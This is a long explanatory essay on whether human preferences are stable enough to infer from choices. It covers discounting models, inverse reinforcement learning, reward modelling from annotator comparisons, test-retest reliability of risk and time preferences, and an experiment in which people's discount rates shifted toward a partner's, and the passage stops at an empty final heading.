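# Are human preferences stable enough to learn from choices? The evidence from social influence

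## What does it take to learn what a person wants from their choices?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they choose. Economists do it to predict how shoppers and drivers will respond to a new price or tax, psychologists do it with questions about money, and engineers do it to build recommendation systems, robots and chatbots. All of them rely on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that picking one option when another was available shows something about which of the two a person values more. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so observers assume that some set of preferences produced the choices and try to infer what those preferences are.

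Inferring preferences from choices is much easier if the preferences stay the same while the observer collects the data, and most methods assume they do. Some of the clearest evidence on whether people's preferences are this stable comes from a simple choice between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later.

### Money now or money later

Suppose Anna can have £80 today or £100 in 30 days, and she takes the £80. To turn that choice into a measurement, psychologists often assume that a reward loses value with delay along a hyperbola:

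V = R / (1 + K × D)

Here R is the amount, D is the delay, and V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person today. K is the discount rate, which sets how fast value falls with delay, so a higher K means less patience. If Anna's K is 0.01 per day, then £100 in 30 days is worth 100 / (1 + 0.01 × 30) to her, which is 100 / 1.3, or about £77, so she would choose the £80. If her K were 0.005, the same £100 would be worth about £87 and she would wait.

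A person whose K is 0.0083 would value the two offers equally, so the observer learns from Anna's choice only that her K is above 0.0083. If the observer then offers her £70 today or the same £100 later, and she waits, her K is below 0.0143. Each well-chosen question narrows the range further.

K measures a taste, meaning the weight a person gives to a feature of an outcome, such as delay or risk. People differ widely in their taste for delay. *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want* (Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan, 2016) measured it in 738 people aged 14 to 24 and found a typical K of about 0.009. With delay counted in days, a person one standard deviation more patient than that would value £100 in 30 days at roughly £96, and a person one standard deviation less patient would value it at roughly £37.

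Hyperbolic discounting can lead a person to reverse a decision even though their discount rate stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a steep discounter who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. So an observer who sees someone reverse a decision can't conclude from that alone that the person's tastes have changed.

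### Where the noise goes

Anna will not always answer the same question the same way, and the formula for V has no room for that. The usual repair is the softmax rule, which turns the gap between two values into a probability:

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + e^((V_now − V_later) / T))

T, the "temperature", sets how large a part chance plays. When T is near zero, Anna nearly always takes the option she values more, and as T grows very large, her choice approaches a coin toss. In the example above, she values the £80 about £3 more than the delayed £100, so she would wait about 4% of the time at T = 1 and about 35% at T = 5.

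An observer can't work out both K and T by repeating a single question. Suppose the observer asks Anna only the £80 question, over and over, and she waits 60% of the time. A K of 0.0081 with T = 1 fits her choices perfectly, but so does a K of 0.0045 with T = 20, which would make her much more patient and much more erratic. Moutoussis and colleagues point out this ambiguity and get round it by varying the amounts and the delays, since K affects only the value of the delayed option while T affects how both options count. Each of their participants answered 60 questions before meeting any social influence. Half came from a standard set, and an algorithm chose the other half as the participant answered, selecting pairs of options to reduce the uncertainty about that participant's K as much as possible.

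Estimating two numbers about one person took sixty questions, asked in a quiet room with the options printed side by side. Harder cases need more data or stronger assumptions, and usually both.

### The same inference in machine learning

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the method from single choices to long sequences of them. It starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who watches expert drivers in traffic and wants a reward function that would make a machine drive the same way.

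The mathematics will look familiar. In each situation s the person can take various actions, and the value of action a is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever is likely to follow:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of the next situation)

β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. It shrinks future rewards by the same proportion at every step, so this version does not produce the reversals of the hyperbola. The probability of each action then follows the softmax rule, with Q in place of V. A typical algorithm guesses a reward function, computes how someone with those rewards would behave, compares the result with the record, and adjusts the guess. Often the reward is a weighted sum of features, in which case the weights are tastes in exactly the sense that K is.

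Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists independently arrived at nearly the same equations for inferring what people want from their choices. However, economists usually assume that choices look random because people choose the best option given circumstances the observer can't see, whereas some of the computer scientists' models treat the randomness as error. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

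Researchers estimate preferences instead of just copying behaviour because preferences are supposed to carry over to circumstances that nobody has observed yet. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that history offered little guide to what a tax cut would do. The researchers used Danish drivers' choices under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what the same drivers would buy under other taxes. This method works only if the drivers keep wanting the same things.

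Chatbot developers use a simpler version. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers i and j have scores r_i and r_j, the probability that a judge prefers i is:

P(i over j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j)))

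This is the softmax rule again, with T set to 1 and scores in place of the money values. If one answer scores one point higher than the other, the judge should pick it about 73% of the time. With a three-point lead, the judge should pick it about 95% of the time. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score does not change the predicted probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the chatbot itself to produce answers that score well.

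*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that researchers can treat both demonstrations and comparisons as noisy choices of the same softmax form, although they look like very different kinds of evidence. A driver demonstrating a route chooses it from all possible routes, while an annotator comparing two answers chooses one of them.

### One set of preferences plus random error

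To fit any of these models, an analyst typically multiplies together the probabilities of all the observed choices and looks for the parameters that make the product largest. The same parameters appear in every term, so Anna's K is the same on question 1 as on question 60, and the scores that explain an annotator's choices on Monday have to explain the choices on Friday too. This method assumes that preferences are stable. Analysts seldom state that assumption as a claim about psychology, but they make it when they write the parameters without a subscript for time or question.

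Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing techniques for aligning AI with human preferences represent those preferences with "a single, static reward function". Reward modelling often assumes that the same function holds across all annotators as well as over time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that the Bradley-Terry model requires one hidden reward function behind all the comparisons, and lists ways in which people violate this requirement. Annotators disagree with each other, and individuals' preferences form cycles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because a different feature of the answers stands out in each pairing.

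The other half of the assumption is that whatever the fixed preferences can't explain is random. Evans and colleagues object that human departures from the ideal are systematic. A person might smoke every day, wish to quit, and regret each cigarette. A model could predict that person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. In one of their simulated examples, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Counting visits suggests that the agent prefers the doughnut shop. Their model allows for the possibility that an agent sets out for the café but gives in to temptation when it passes the doughnut shop. It estimated a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café.

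That's a modest number, and it shows how much the answer depends on what the analyst includes in the model. If the model doesn't allow tastes to change, a real change of taste will show up as something else, most likely noise.

### Three meanings of "stable"

People who ask whether preferences are stable may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One is stability over time, which means that Anna's K would come out the same if she answered the same questions next month and nothing much had happened to her in between. Psychologists have usually expected this, and have treated the discount rate as something like a personality trait.

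Preferences also need to be stable across ways of asking. Anna might look patient when the questions concern £100 and impatient when they concern £10, or rank options differently when she scores them singly than when she compares them in pairs. Lambert cites research on human-computer interaction which found that the visual display of choices influences what people prefer. If so, what a learner infers from the data partly reflects how the choices were displayed.

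Another kind of stability is whether preferences stay the same after exposure to other people. Anna's own K may change after she learns what somebody else would choose. Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015), in *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, found that people's discount rates moved toward those of a partner whose choices they had learned to predict.

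A person's answers can be consistent over time and still depend on who they are with. Someone who spends years among the same friends might give the same answers every year, yet change them during an afternoon with a stranger. Their high score on a repeated test would then reflect a stable environment as much as stable preferences. A system that learns from people's choices in one setting and acts in another therefore needs more than evidence that their answers repeat when nothing has changed.

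### Taste and belief

People's choices can change while their tastes stay the same. Moutoussis and colleagues give the example of a person who switches from choosing oranges to choosing apples after gathering from other people that oranges don't sell. This person likes oranges as much as before but has changed their belief about whether oranges will sell.

The same confusion can arise in the money questions. Suppose Anna's K is 0.005, so that £100 in 30 days is worth £87 to her, but she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the experimenter will never pay. Nine tenths of £87 is about £78, so she takes the £80. An observer who assumes that she trusts the experimenter will conclude that her K is above 0.0083 and overestimate her impatience. If she later sees someone else choose to wait for delayed payments, she may start to wait too, perhaps only because she now trusts the experimenter more.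 Anyone who wants to show that other people change our tastes has to rule out this kind of change in beliefs.

Evans and colleagues built a version of the problem with restaurants. An agent takes a roundabout route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. It may have gone the long way to avoid a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or it may have wanted noodles and not known the noodle shop was closed. The walk is evidence that the agent likes noodles if the observer thinks it probably believed the noodle shop was open, but it is not evidence either way if the agent knew the shop was closed.

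More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. Rawat and Rust explain that choices reveal only differences in value between actions, and that many combinations of rewards, beliefs and discounting produce identical behaviour. Researchers deal with this by assuming some of these in order to infer the rest. They may assume that people's beliefs match the true odds, and they often treat the discount factor as known, which is a problem if they are trying to learn how patient people are. They can also assume the reward and infer beliefs. Because professional tennis players presumably want to win the game, researchers have used their serves to infer what they believe about their chances.

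Another option is to watch the same person in two environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that this can identify the person's rewards, up to a constant, when the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes. The proof covers a person whose rewards are the same in both environments, so one of the best remedies for the ambiguity relies even more on the assumption of fixed preferences.

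This matters for AI because developers still train models on human judgments. In a November 2026 revision of his textbook, Lambert describes preference data as the engine of this training. Developers have other methods for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. They also combine human feedback with AI-generated feedback, in proportions that the leading companies do not publish. But for style, tone and other qualities that are hard to specify, they still collect comparisons from paid annotators and from ordinary users who see two answers and click on one. Lambert notes that an annotator's preferences may shift over a long run of examples, while the training treats each judgment as independent of the earlier ones.

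Those judgments also mix taste with belief. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as the product of instructions, cultural context, time pressure and ambiguity, and warns that a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The labeller may simply have believed the answer, with no special liking for confidence. Either way, the comparison goes into the dataset, and the formula gives the confident answer a higher score.

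## How stable are measured preferences when nobody is influencing them?

If Anna's K is lower after an afternoon with a patient friend, the friend may have changed it, but it might have been lower anyway. Before researchers can attribute a shift to social influence, they need to know how much people's scores change when nothing in particular has happened to them.

Psychologists usually measure stability by giving the same people the same test twice and correlating the two sets of scores. They call this correlation test-retest reliability. A correlation of 1 means the first score predicts the second perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't predict it at all. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.8 as good evidence that a measure is reliable, usually when the tests are one or two weeks apart.

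### Discount rates over weeks and months

By that standard, discount rates are fairly stable. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* reports that Kirby (2009) found test-retest correlations of 0.77 over five weeks and 0.71 over a year. The paper's own experiment measured people's discount rates in virtual reality three times, about four days apart on average, and found them about as reliable as those measured in an ordinary laboratory.

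*Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* reports a lower correlation, 0.51, between two sittings of a standard questionnaire of money choices taken by 97 people. Two new measures, tested on the same people's phones, had correlations of 0.66 and 0.41. Because the same people took all three, much of the difference must come from the measures.

*Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* describes an experiment that tested people on three occasions. For delay discounting, the correlations between pairs of occasions ranged from 0.52 to 0.59. For probability discounting, which measures how fast a reward loses value as it becomes less likely, they ranged from 0.38 to 0.61. The first and last occasions did not have the lowest correlation, although they should have if people's tastes had been drifting steadily. This pattern fits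 noise in the test better than a change in people's tastes.

### How a noisy test makes a fixed taste look unstable

Suppose each person's score is their true taste plus a random error, and the error is different every time they take the test. If nobody's taste changes, the retest correlation will be:

r = (variance of true tastes) / (variance of true tastes + variance of errors)

If true tastes have a standard deviation of 10 points across people and errors have a standard deviation of 5, the variances are the squares of these, 100 and 25, so r = 100/125 = 0.8. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 10, r = 100/200 = 0.5. In both cases, everyone's taste is the same on the two occasions.

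Asking more questions helps, because independent errors partly cancel out. A test four times as long would halve the standard deviation of the errors, which in this example would raise the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8. A low correlation may therefore simply mean that the test was too short.

Real changes of taste also lower the correlation. In the simplest case, the observed correlation is the test's reliability multiplied by the correlation between people's true tastes on the two occasions. If tastes didn't change over Kirby's five-week interval, the test's reliability was 0.77, and the correlation between true tastes a year apart was roughly 0.71/0.77, or 0.92. Under that assumption, most of the apparent instability over the year was already present after five weeks and was probably noise.

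Noise can also look like social influence. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.7 and a person scores two standard deviations above average for impatience. Part of that extreme score is probably luck, so their expected score on a second test is 1.4 standard deviations above average. If they met a more patient partner in between, they would seem to have moved 0.6 of a standard deviation toward the partner, even if they had ignored the partner. One remedy is to assign partners at random, so that some impatient people get a partner who is even less patient. Their second scores will still tend to fall toward the average, but this now moves them away from their partner.

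### Risk: questionnaires and choice tasks

There is much more evidence on risk preferences, and how stable they appear depends heavily on how researchers measure them. They might ask people how willing they are to take risks, or how often they smoke, drink or gamble. Or they might give people a task, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that earns money until it bursts.

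In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of all three kinds to 1,507 adults, and 109 of them repeated the measures six months later. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 measures from 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents. Their model separates random error from real change, so their reliability figure is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

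| Kind of measure | Correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Estimated reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72) | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.70) |
| Reported frequency of risky activities | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.77) | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) |
| Choice tasks | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.63) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. Choice tasks come last in both columns, although the columns measure slightly different things. A reliability of 0.25 means that three quarters of the variation between people's scores is noise. Bagaïni and colleagues found that choice tasks were less reliable even than questionnaires about people's moods.

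The average for reported activities covers a wide range, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Preferences themselves also change somewhat. Correlations fall as the interval between measurements grows, especially for the two kinds of self-report, and people's stated willingness to take risks is most stable in middle age. According to *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?*, an earlier review by Chuang and Schechter (2015) concluded that risk attitudes are moderately stable over time.

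This is awkward for revealed preference. Economists have often preferred choices to questionnaires because answering a question has no real consequences, yet people's answers about themselves are more stable over time than their choices. Frey and colleagues cite evidence that this stability reflects more than a fixed and possibly mistaken self-image. In research on impulsivity, self-reports correlate at about 0.5 with what other people say about the person, while behavioural tasks correlate with those reports at only about 0.1. They suggest that people answer questionnaires by recalling many real episodes from their lives, while a laboratory task records a few minutes of choices in an unfamiliar game.

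Noise only partly explains why measures of risk preference disagree. In Frey and colleagues' study, the choice tasks hardly agreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.08. When they corrected all the correlations for the unreliability of the measures, the gap between choice tasks and questionnaires remained. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well different measures agreed. Someone who takes risks in a balloon task may not take them with lotteries, in which case there is no single taste for risk that all the tasks measure badly.

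Frey and colleagues found some evidence for a general taste for risk. They extracted a common factor from their 39 measures, and it had a retest correlation of 0.85. The factor reflected the questionnaires and reported activities, and had little or nothing to do with the choice tasks.

### Everyone can move at once

Even a perfect retest correlation would not show that tastes had stayed the same, because a correlation compares people's positions relative to each other and misses any change they all share. If everybody's K doubled overnight, the correlation between the old and new values would be exactly 1. But Anna, whose K was 0.01, would now have a K of 0.02, and £100 in 30 days would be worth £62.50 to her instead of £77.

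*Isolating the delay component of impulsive choice in adolescent rats* measured each rat's discounting twice. The first score explained about 76% of the variation in the second, a correlation of about 0.87. But by the second measurement the rats had become more impatient on average, perhaps because they were growing up or because of their experience with the task.

Something similar may happen to people in a crisis. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) measured the preferences of 2,266 people daily during 2020. Their patience and risk aversion moved from day to day with the daily change in national Covid-19 hospitalisations. However, the same preferences looked stable in comparisons between whole waves of the survey. It is hard to tell from the study whether people's tastes changed or only their beliefs, since someone who expects to fall ill has good reason to want the money now.

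A change in how randomly people choose can also look like a change in taste. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) points out that most risk tasks misclassify random choices as risk-seeking. If a careful person would take the gamble on two questions out of ten, someone who answers by tossing a coin will take it on about five and look more risk-seeking. If people are tired or distracted when they are tested again, their measured taste for risk may therefore rise even though they like risk no more than before.

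Researchers studying social influence therefore need both a reliable test and a comparison group that takes it twice without meeting a partner. This group shows how much the average score changes without a partner's influence.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Asking people about a preference sometimes seems to help produce it. The discussion so far has instead treated a taste as something a person has before being asked, which the test measures more or less well.

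The classic demonstration is the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. Given one bet that almost certainly pays $4 and another that has about a 30% chance of paying $16, many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning it. The economists Grether and Plott suspected that the effect would disappear in careful experiments with real money, but it persisted when they ran such experiments in 1979.

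Most of these reversals go in the same direction, so they aren't noise. Random errors would go in both directions about equally often. Asking more people, or asking the same people again, would only confirm that the answer depends on the method. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite reversals as evidence that people often construct their preferences on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Some researchers go further and doubt that any true preference lies behind the constructed ones.

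Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that a constructed preference can look orderly, because an arbitrary number can affect how much people offer overall and still leave the order of their offers sensible. They asked students whether they would buy various products, such as wine and a cordless keyboard, for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth typically offered about three times as much as those in the bottom fifth. Yet nearly all students offered more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

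Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) later repeated the procedure and found very weak effects with ordinary consumer goods and none with lotteries. The original result is therefore poor evidence that a random number will reliably triple what people pay. It still illustrates why consistent choices don't prove that preferences are stable. A learner that saw only one student's prices would find them coherent and might fit them very well, but it would have no sign that another number would have produced different prices.

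### Do the people who label AI outputs agree with themselves?

Developers usually ask an annotator about each pair of responses only once, so most datasets can't show whether the same person would make the same choice again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found that researchers in language processing rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves. In their experiments, annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks.

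*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on preferences between chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. One of the answers drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. This figure was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the overall figure could easily be ten points too high or too low.

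The standard formula can account for this inconsistency without any change of taste. Suppose an annotator has a fixed preference for one answer and picks it 80% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points in the Bradley-Terry model. The annotator would then pick the same answer twice in a row 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The formula also predicts that close calls will flip more often than clear ones, as they did here. The researchers still considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use, so they trained and tested their model only on the clear ones.

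People rate things more consistently when their ratings depend less on personal taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Their second rating matched the first exactly in 19 of 24 cases for similarity of meaning and 16 of 24 for overall similarity, and was never more than one point off.

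Ghafouri and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100, and found 683 pairs of ratings that the same person had given for near-identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs, the scores were at least 15 points apart. However, the chatbot's responses were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs, and giving different scores to different answers is not inconsistent. The strictest test left 44 pairs with the same prompt, response and model. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 pairs, people had given a score without having a real opinion. Because the researchers selected all 44 for being inconsistent, these cases show that such swings occur but not how often.

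Ratings also vary with wording. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were, and Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning. About 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The less consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so averaging over all annotators may not cancel out the inconsistency. Part of that difference could be an artefact of the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

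Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if someone changed their answers. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times each, the explanation page showed them the response they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. They failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the rejected response for qualities that their actual choice lacked. This doesn't measure how often they would have repeated their choices, and many may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. But Wu also cites earlier experiments with photographs of faces, in which telling people they had preferred a face made them more likely to choose it later.

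## Do people's own choices move toward those of someone they have learned to predict?

Garvert and colleagues measured participants' discount rates before and after they learned to predict a partner's choices. On average, participants' rates moved toward the partner's, though nobody had asked or paid them to agree with the partner.

### Choosing on someone else's behalf

The experiment uses a delegated choice task, in which people choose between money now and money later, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for someone else. Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012) had used the task in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice* to study how the brain represents other people's preferences. They screened 87 people and paired each of the ten most patient with one of the ten least patient. Participants learned by trial and error what their partner had chosen on a questionnaire,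 and then the two met. Each later made new choices in a brain scanner, for themselves in some blocks and for their partner in others. One choice of each kind paid real money to the person it was made for.

Nicolle and colleagues found that activity in the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, followed whichever values mattered for the choice at hand, so it followed Anna's values when she chose for herself and her partner's when she chose for the partner. Activity in the upper part followed the values of the person she was not choosing for. The two parts were therefore not divided between a person's own values and other people's, a possibility the researchers had considered. Garvert and colleagues reasoned that if the same brain cells help to value options for both people, learning a partner's taste might alter the learner's own.

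In their behavioural experiment, 27 volunteers with an average age of 24 went through three blocks. In block 1 they made 100 choices for themselves. In block 2 they chose for the partner, and after each choice they learned whether the partner had chosen the same option. The block ended once they got 85% of the last 20 choices right, or after 60 choices. In block 3 they made 200 more choices, alternating between ten for themselves and ten for the partner.

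The participants believed that their partner was a person playing in a neighbouring room, but a computer simulated the partner's choices. It used the hyperbolic formula, with softmax noise to make the partner slightly inconsistent. It set the partner's log discount rate one unit above or below the participant's own, which was estimated from their answers in block 1. Su, Garvert and colleagues (2024), in *Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence*, used a version of the same task and specify base-10 logarithms, so one unit is a tenfold difference in K.

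The £100 in 30 days is worth about £77 to Anna, whose K is 0.01. It would be worth about £97 to a patient partner with a K of 0.001, and only £25 to an impatient partner with a K of 0.1.

### Measuring the shift

Garvert and colleagues expressed each participant's movement as a fraction of the distance to the partner:

shift = (log K_self, after − log K_self, before) / (log K_partner − log K_self, before)

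A shift of 0 means the participant's discount rate did not change, and a shift of 1 means they fully adopted their partner's rate. A negative shift means their rate moved away from their partner's.

Suppose Anna starts with a K of 0.01 and learns about the patient partner, whose K is 0.001. In block 3 her own K comes out at 0.005. The base-10 logs of these numbers are −2, −3 and about −2.3, so:

shift = (−2.3 − (−2)) / (−3 − (−2)) = −0.3 / −1 = 0.3

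Anna has moved 30% of the way to her partner. She would now wait for the £100 instead of taking £80 today. If her partner had been more impatient than she was, with a log K of −1, the same change would have given a shift of −0.3, because she would have moved away from her partner.

The formula uses the partner's K implied by the participant's choices for the partner in block 2, which may differ from the K the computer used. This makes the ratio unreliable for people who learned badly. If Anna's choices for her partner implied a log K of −2.2, the denominator would be only −0.2, and her modest change would produce a shift of 1.5. Garvert and colleagues therefore excluded anyone whose estimate of the partner was less than 0.3 units from their own discount rate, along with anyone whose shift was more than three standard deviations from the mean. These exclusions are sensible, but they limit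 the results to people who had noticed a difference between themselves and the partner. Reiter, Moutoussis and colleagues (2021), in *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, avoided the problem by measuring the change in log K toward the partner without dividing it.

### A person, a computer and a sorting rule

The participants' discount rates shifted toward the partner's (t(21) = 3.06, p = 0.006). The average shift was 3.06 times its standard error. The 21 is one less than the number of people in the analysis, so 22 of the original 27 remained. If the true average shift were zero, a result at least this far from zero would occur in about six experiments out of a thousand.

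Not everyone moved toward the partner. With 22 people, a t of 3.06 means the average shift was about 0.65 standard deviations above zero. If the shifts followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of participants would have scored below zero, though some of that spread is measurement noise.

The participants' choices for the partner, however, implied about the same discount rate in block 3 as in block 2 (p = 0.33), with no significant bias toward the participants' own rate. So they had not simply blended the two sets of preferences.

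Garvert and colleagues also ran the task with participants who knew they were choosing for a computer. Their discount rates shifted as well (t(22) = 3.89, p < 0.001). People have little reason to seek a computer's approval, so this result counts against the idea that participants were following a social norm. A change in beliefs also becomes a less likely explanation, since participants can't learn from a computer's choices whether the experimenter will really pay. But Garvert and colleagues acknowledge that people often treat computers as social partners, so neither argument is conclusive.

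Computers don't always have this effect. *Social conformity is a heuristic when individual risky decision-making is disrupted* reproduces a control experiment by Chung and colleagues in which 30 people chose between gambles after seeing two computers' picks. The picks made no detectable difference, but the researchers had told participants that they were random, so there was no preference to learn. In Garvert and colleagues' task, the computer had a consistent discount rate that participants had to work out.

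Another possibility is that participants got used to giving the partner's answers and carried on giving them. Garvert and colleagues tested this with a sorting task, and a little algebra shows why it is a clever control. A person with hyperbolic discounting waits if R_later / (1 + K × D) is greater than R_now, which is the same as saying:

R_later / R_now > 1 + K × D

On a graph with the delay along the bottom and the ratio of the two amounts up the side, the right-hand side is a straight line with slope K. The person waits if an offer is above the line and takes the money now if it is below. In the sorting task, participants saw each pair of offers as a dot on such a graph and learned from feedback which side of an invisible line it fell on. They could therefore learn to give a partner's answers without thinking about what anyone would prefer.

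Their own discount rates did not shift (t(24) = 0.61, p = 0.55). Because this group took the test twice without meeting a partner, retesting alone is less likely to explain the other results. But an experiment with 25 people could easily miss a small shift. Garvert and colleagues tested whether each condition's shift differed from zero. Finding a significant shift in one condition but not another is weaker evidence that the conditions differ than a direct test of the difference would be.

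The sorting task removes both the partner and any need to imagine what a sum of money is worth after a delay. A computer partner was enough to produce the shift, so the second difference may be the important one. Garvert and colleagues conclude that people shift when they use their own discounting process to work out a partner's choices, whether or not the partner is human.

### Do the two sets of values overlap in the brain?

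Garvert and colleagues then scanned 27 people while they learned the preferences of one partner, the "novel other". The participants had already learned the preferences of another partner, the "familiar other", before the scan. One partner was more patient than the participant and the other less patient, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. A general drift toward patience would therefore have moved some people toward a given partner and others away, and these shifts would have roughly cancelled out.

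Participants' discount rates shifted toward the familiar partner during training (t(23) = 3.17, p = 0.004) and then toward the novel partner in the scanner (t(23) = 3.05, p = 0.006). The second shift is harder to interpret because Garvert and colleagues measured it from participants' discount rates after the first shift. Suppose training with a patient partner lowers Anna's discount rate, K, from 0.01 to 0.005. If that influence wears off during the scan, her K will drift back up to 0.01, which would count as a shift toward the impatient novel partner even if she had ignored that partner. Su and colleagues later guarded against this by judging the direction of every shift against the participant's first block.

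After learning about the novel partner, participants also shifted their estimate of the familiar partner's choices toward the novel partner's (t(24) = 2.87, p = 0.008), by a similar absolute amount to the shift in their own choices. This fits the idea of shared machinery, but participants may also have changed their general sense of how much delays matter and then applied it to everyone.

To test directly whether valuing offers for oneself and for a partner involves some of the same brain cells, the researchers used a technique called repetition suppression. A brain scanner measures only the combined activity of a great many cells, but when something engages the same cells twice in quick succession, the second response is usually weaker. Participants rated single offers on a four-point scale for how happy they themselves, the familiar partner or the novel partner would be with each one. If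 the brain's response to valuing an offer for the partner is weaker just after valuing one for oneself, the two valuations probably share some cells.

The overlap grew as people learned. Suppression between self and novel partner increased from the first block to the last, relative to suppression between self and familiar partner, and the medial prefrontal cortex was the only region where the increase survived whole-brain correction. This is the expected result if the cells represent value in the same way for everyone, because the person's discount rate approaches the partner's. The overlap should have shrunk if people started by using their own values as a stand-in for the partner's and gradually built a separate model of the partner. Tiredness or practice is an unlikely explanation for the increase, because either should have affected suppression for both partners alike.

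People whose overlap grew more also shifted more toward the novel partner (r = 0.54, p = 0.007). With about two dozen people, this correlation is very imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The data also don't establish that the growth in overlap has a special connection to a person's own taste. The growth did not significantly predict changes in people's estimates of the familiar partner (r = 0.15, p = 0.46), but when Garvert and colleagues compared the two relationships directly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.24).

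Garvert and colleagues' explanation of what drives the change has weaker support. They calculated how surprising each of the partner's choices would be to the participant, as 1 minus the probability that the participant would have chosen the same. If Anna had a 35% chance of waiting and her partner waits, her surprise is 0.65. Activity in the striatum, a deep brain region important for learning from errors, seemed to rise with this surprise. People with a stronger striatal response also shifted more (r = 0.50) and had a larger increase in overlap (r = 0.41). The researchers propose that surprise changes the cells in the medial prefrontal cortex, which in turn changes the person's preferences.

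However, the striatal cluster did not survive correction for multiple tests (corrected p = 0.84), so chance alone would very often produce a cluster like it somewhere in the brain. A frontal region responded reliably to surprise, but its response barely correlated with the change in overlap (r = 0.04). The more usual kind of prediction error, the gap between what participants expected the partner to do and what the partner did, produced no significant activity anywhere. The statistical test of the whole causal chain was significant, but it used correlations among the same small group of people, and correlations can't show which change caused which. Studying people with damage to the region would be a stronger test, and *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence* describes giving the task to such people.

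### Repeating the experiment

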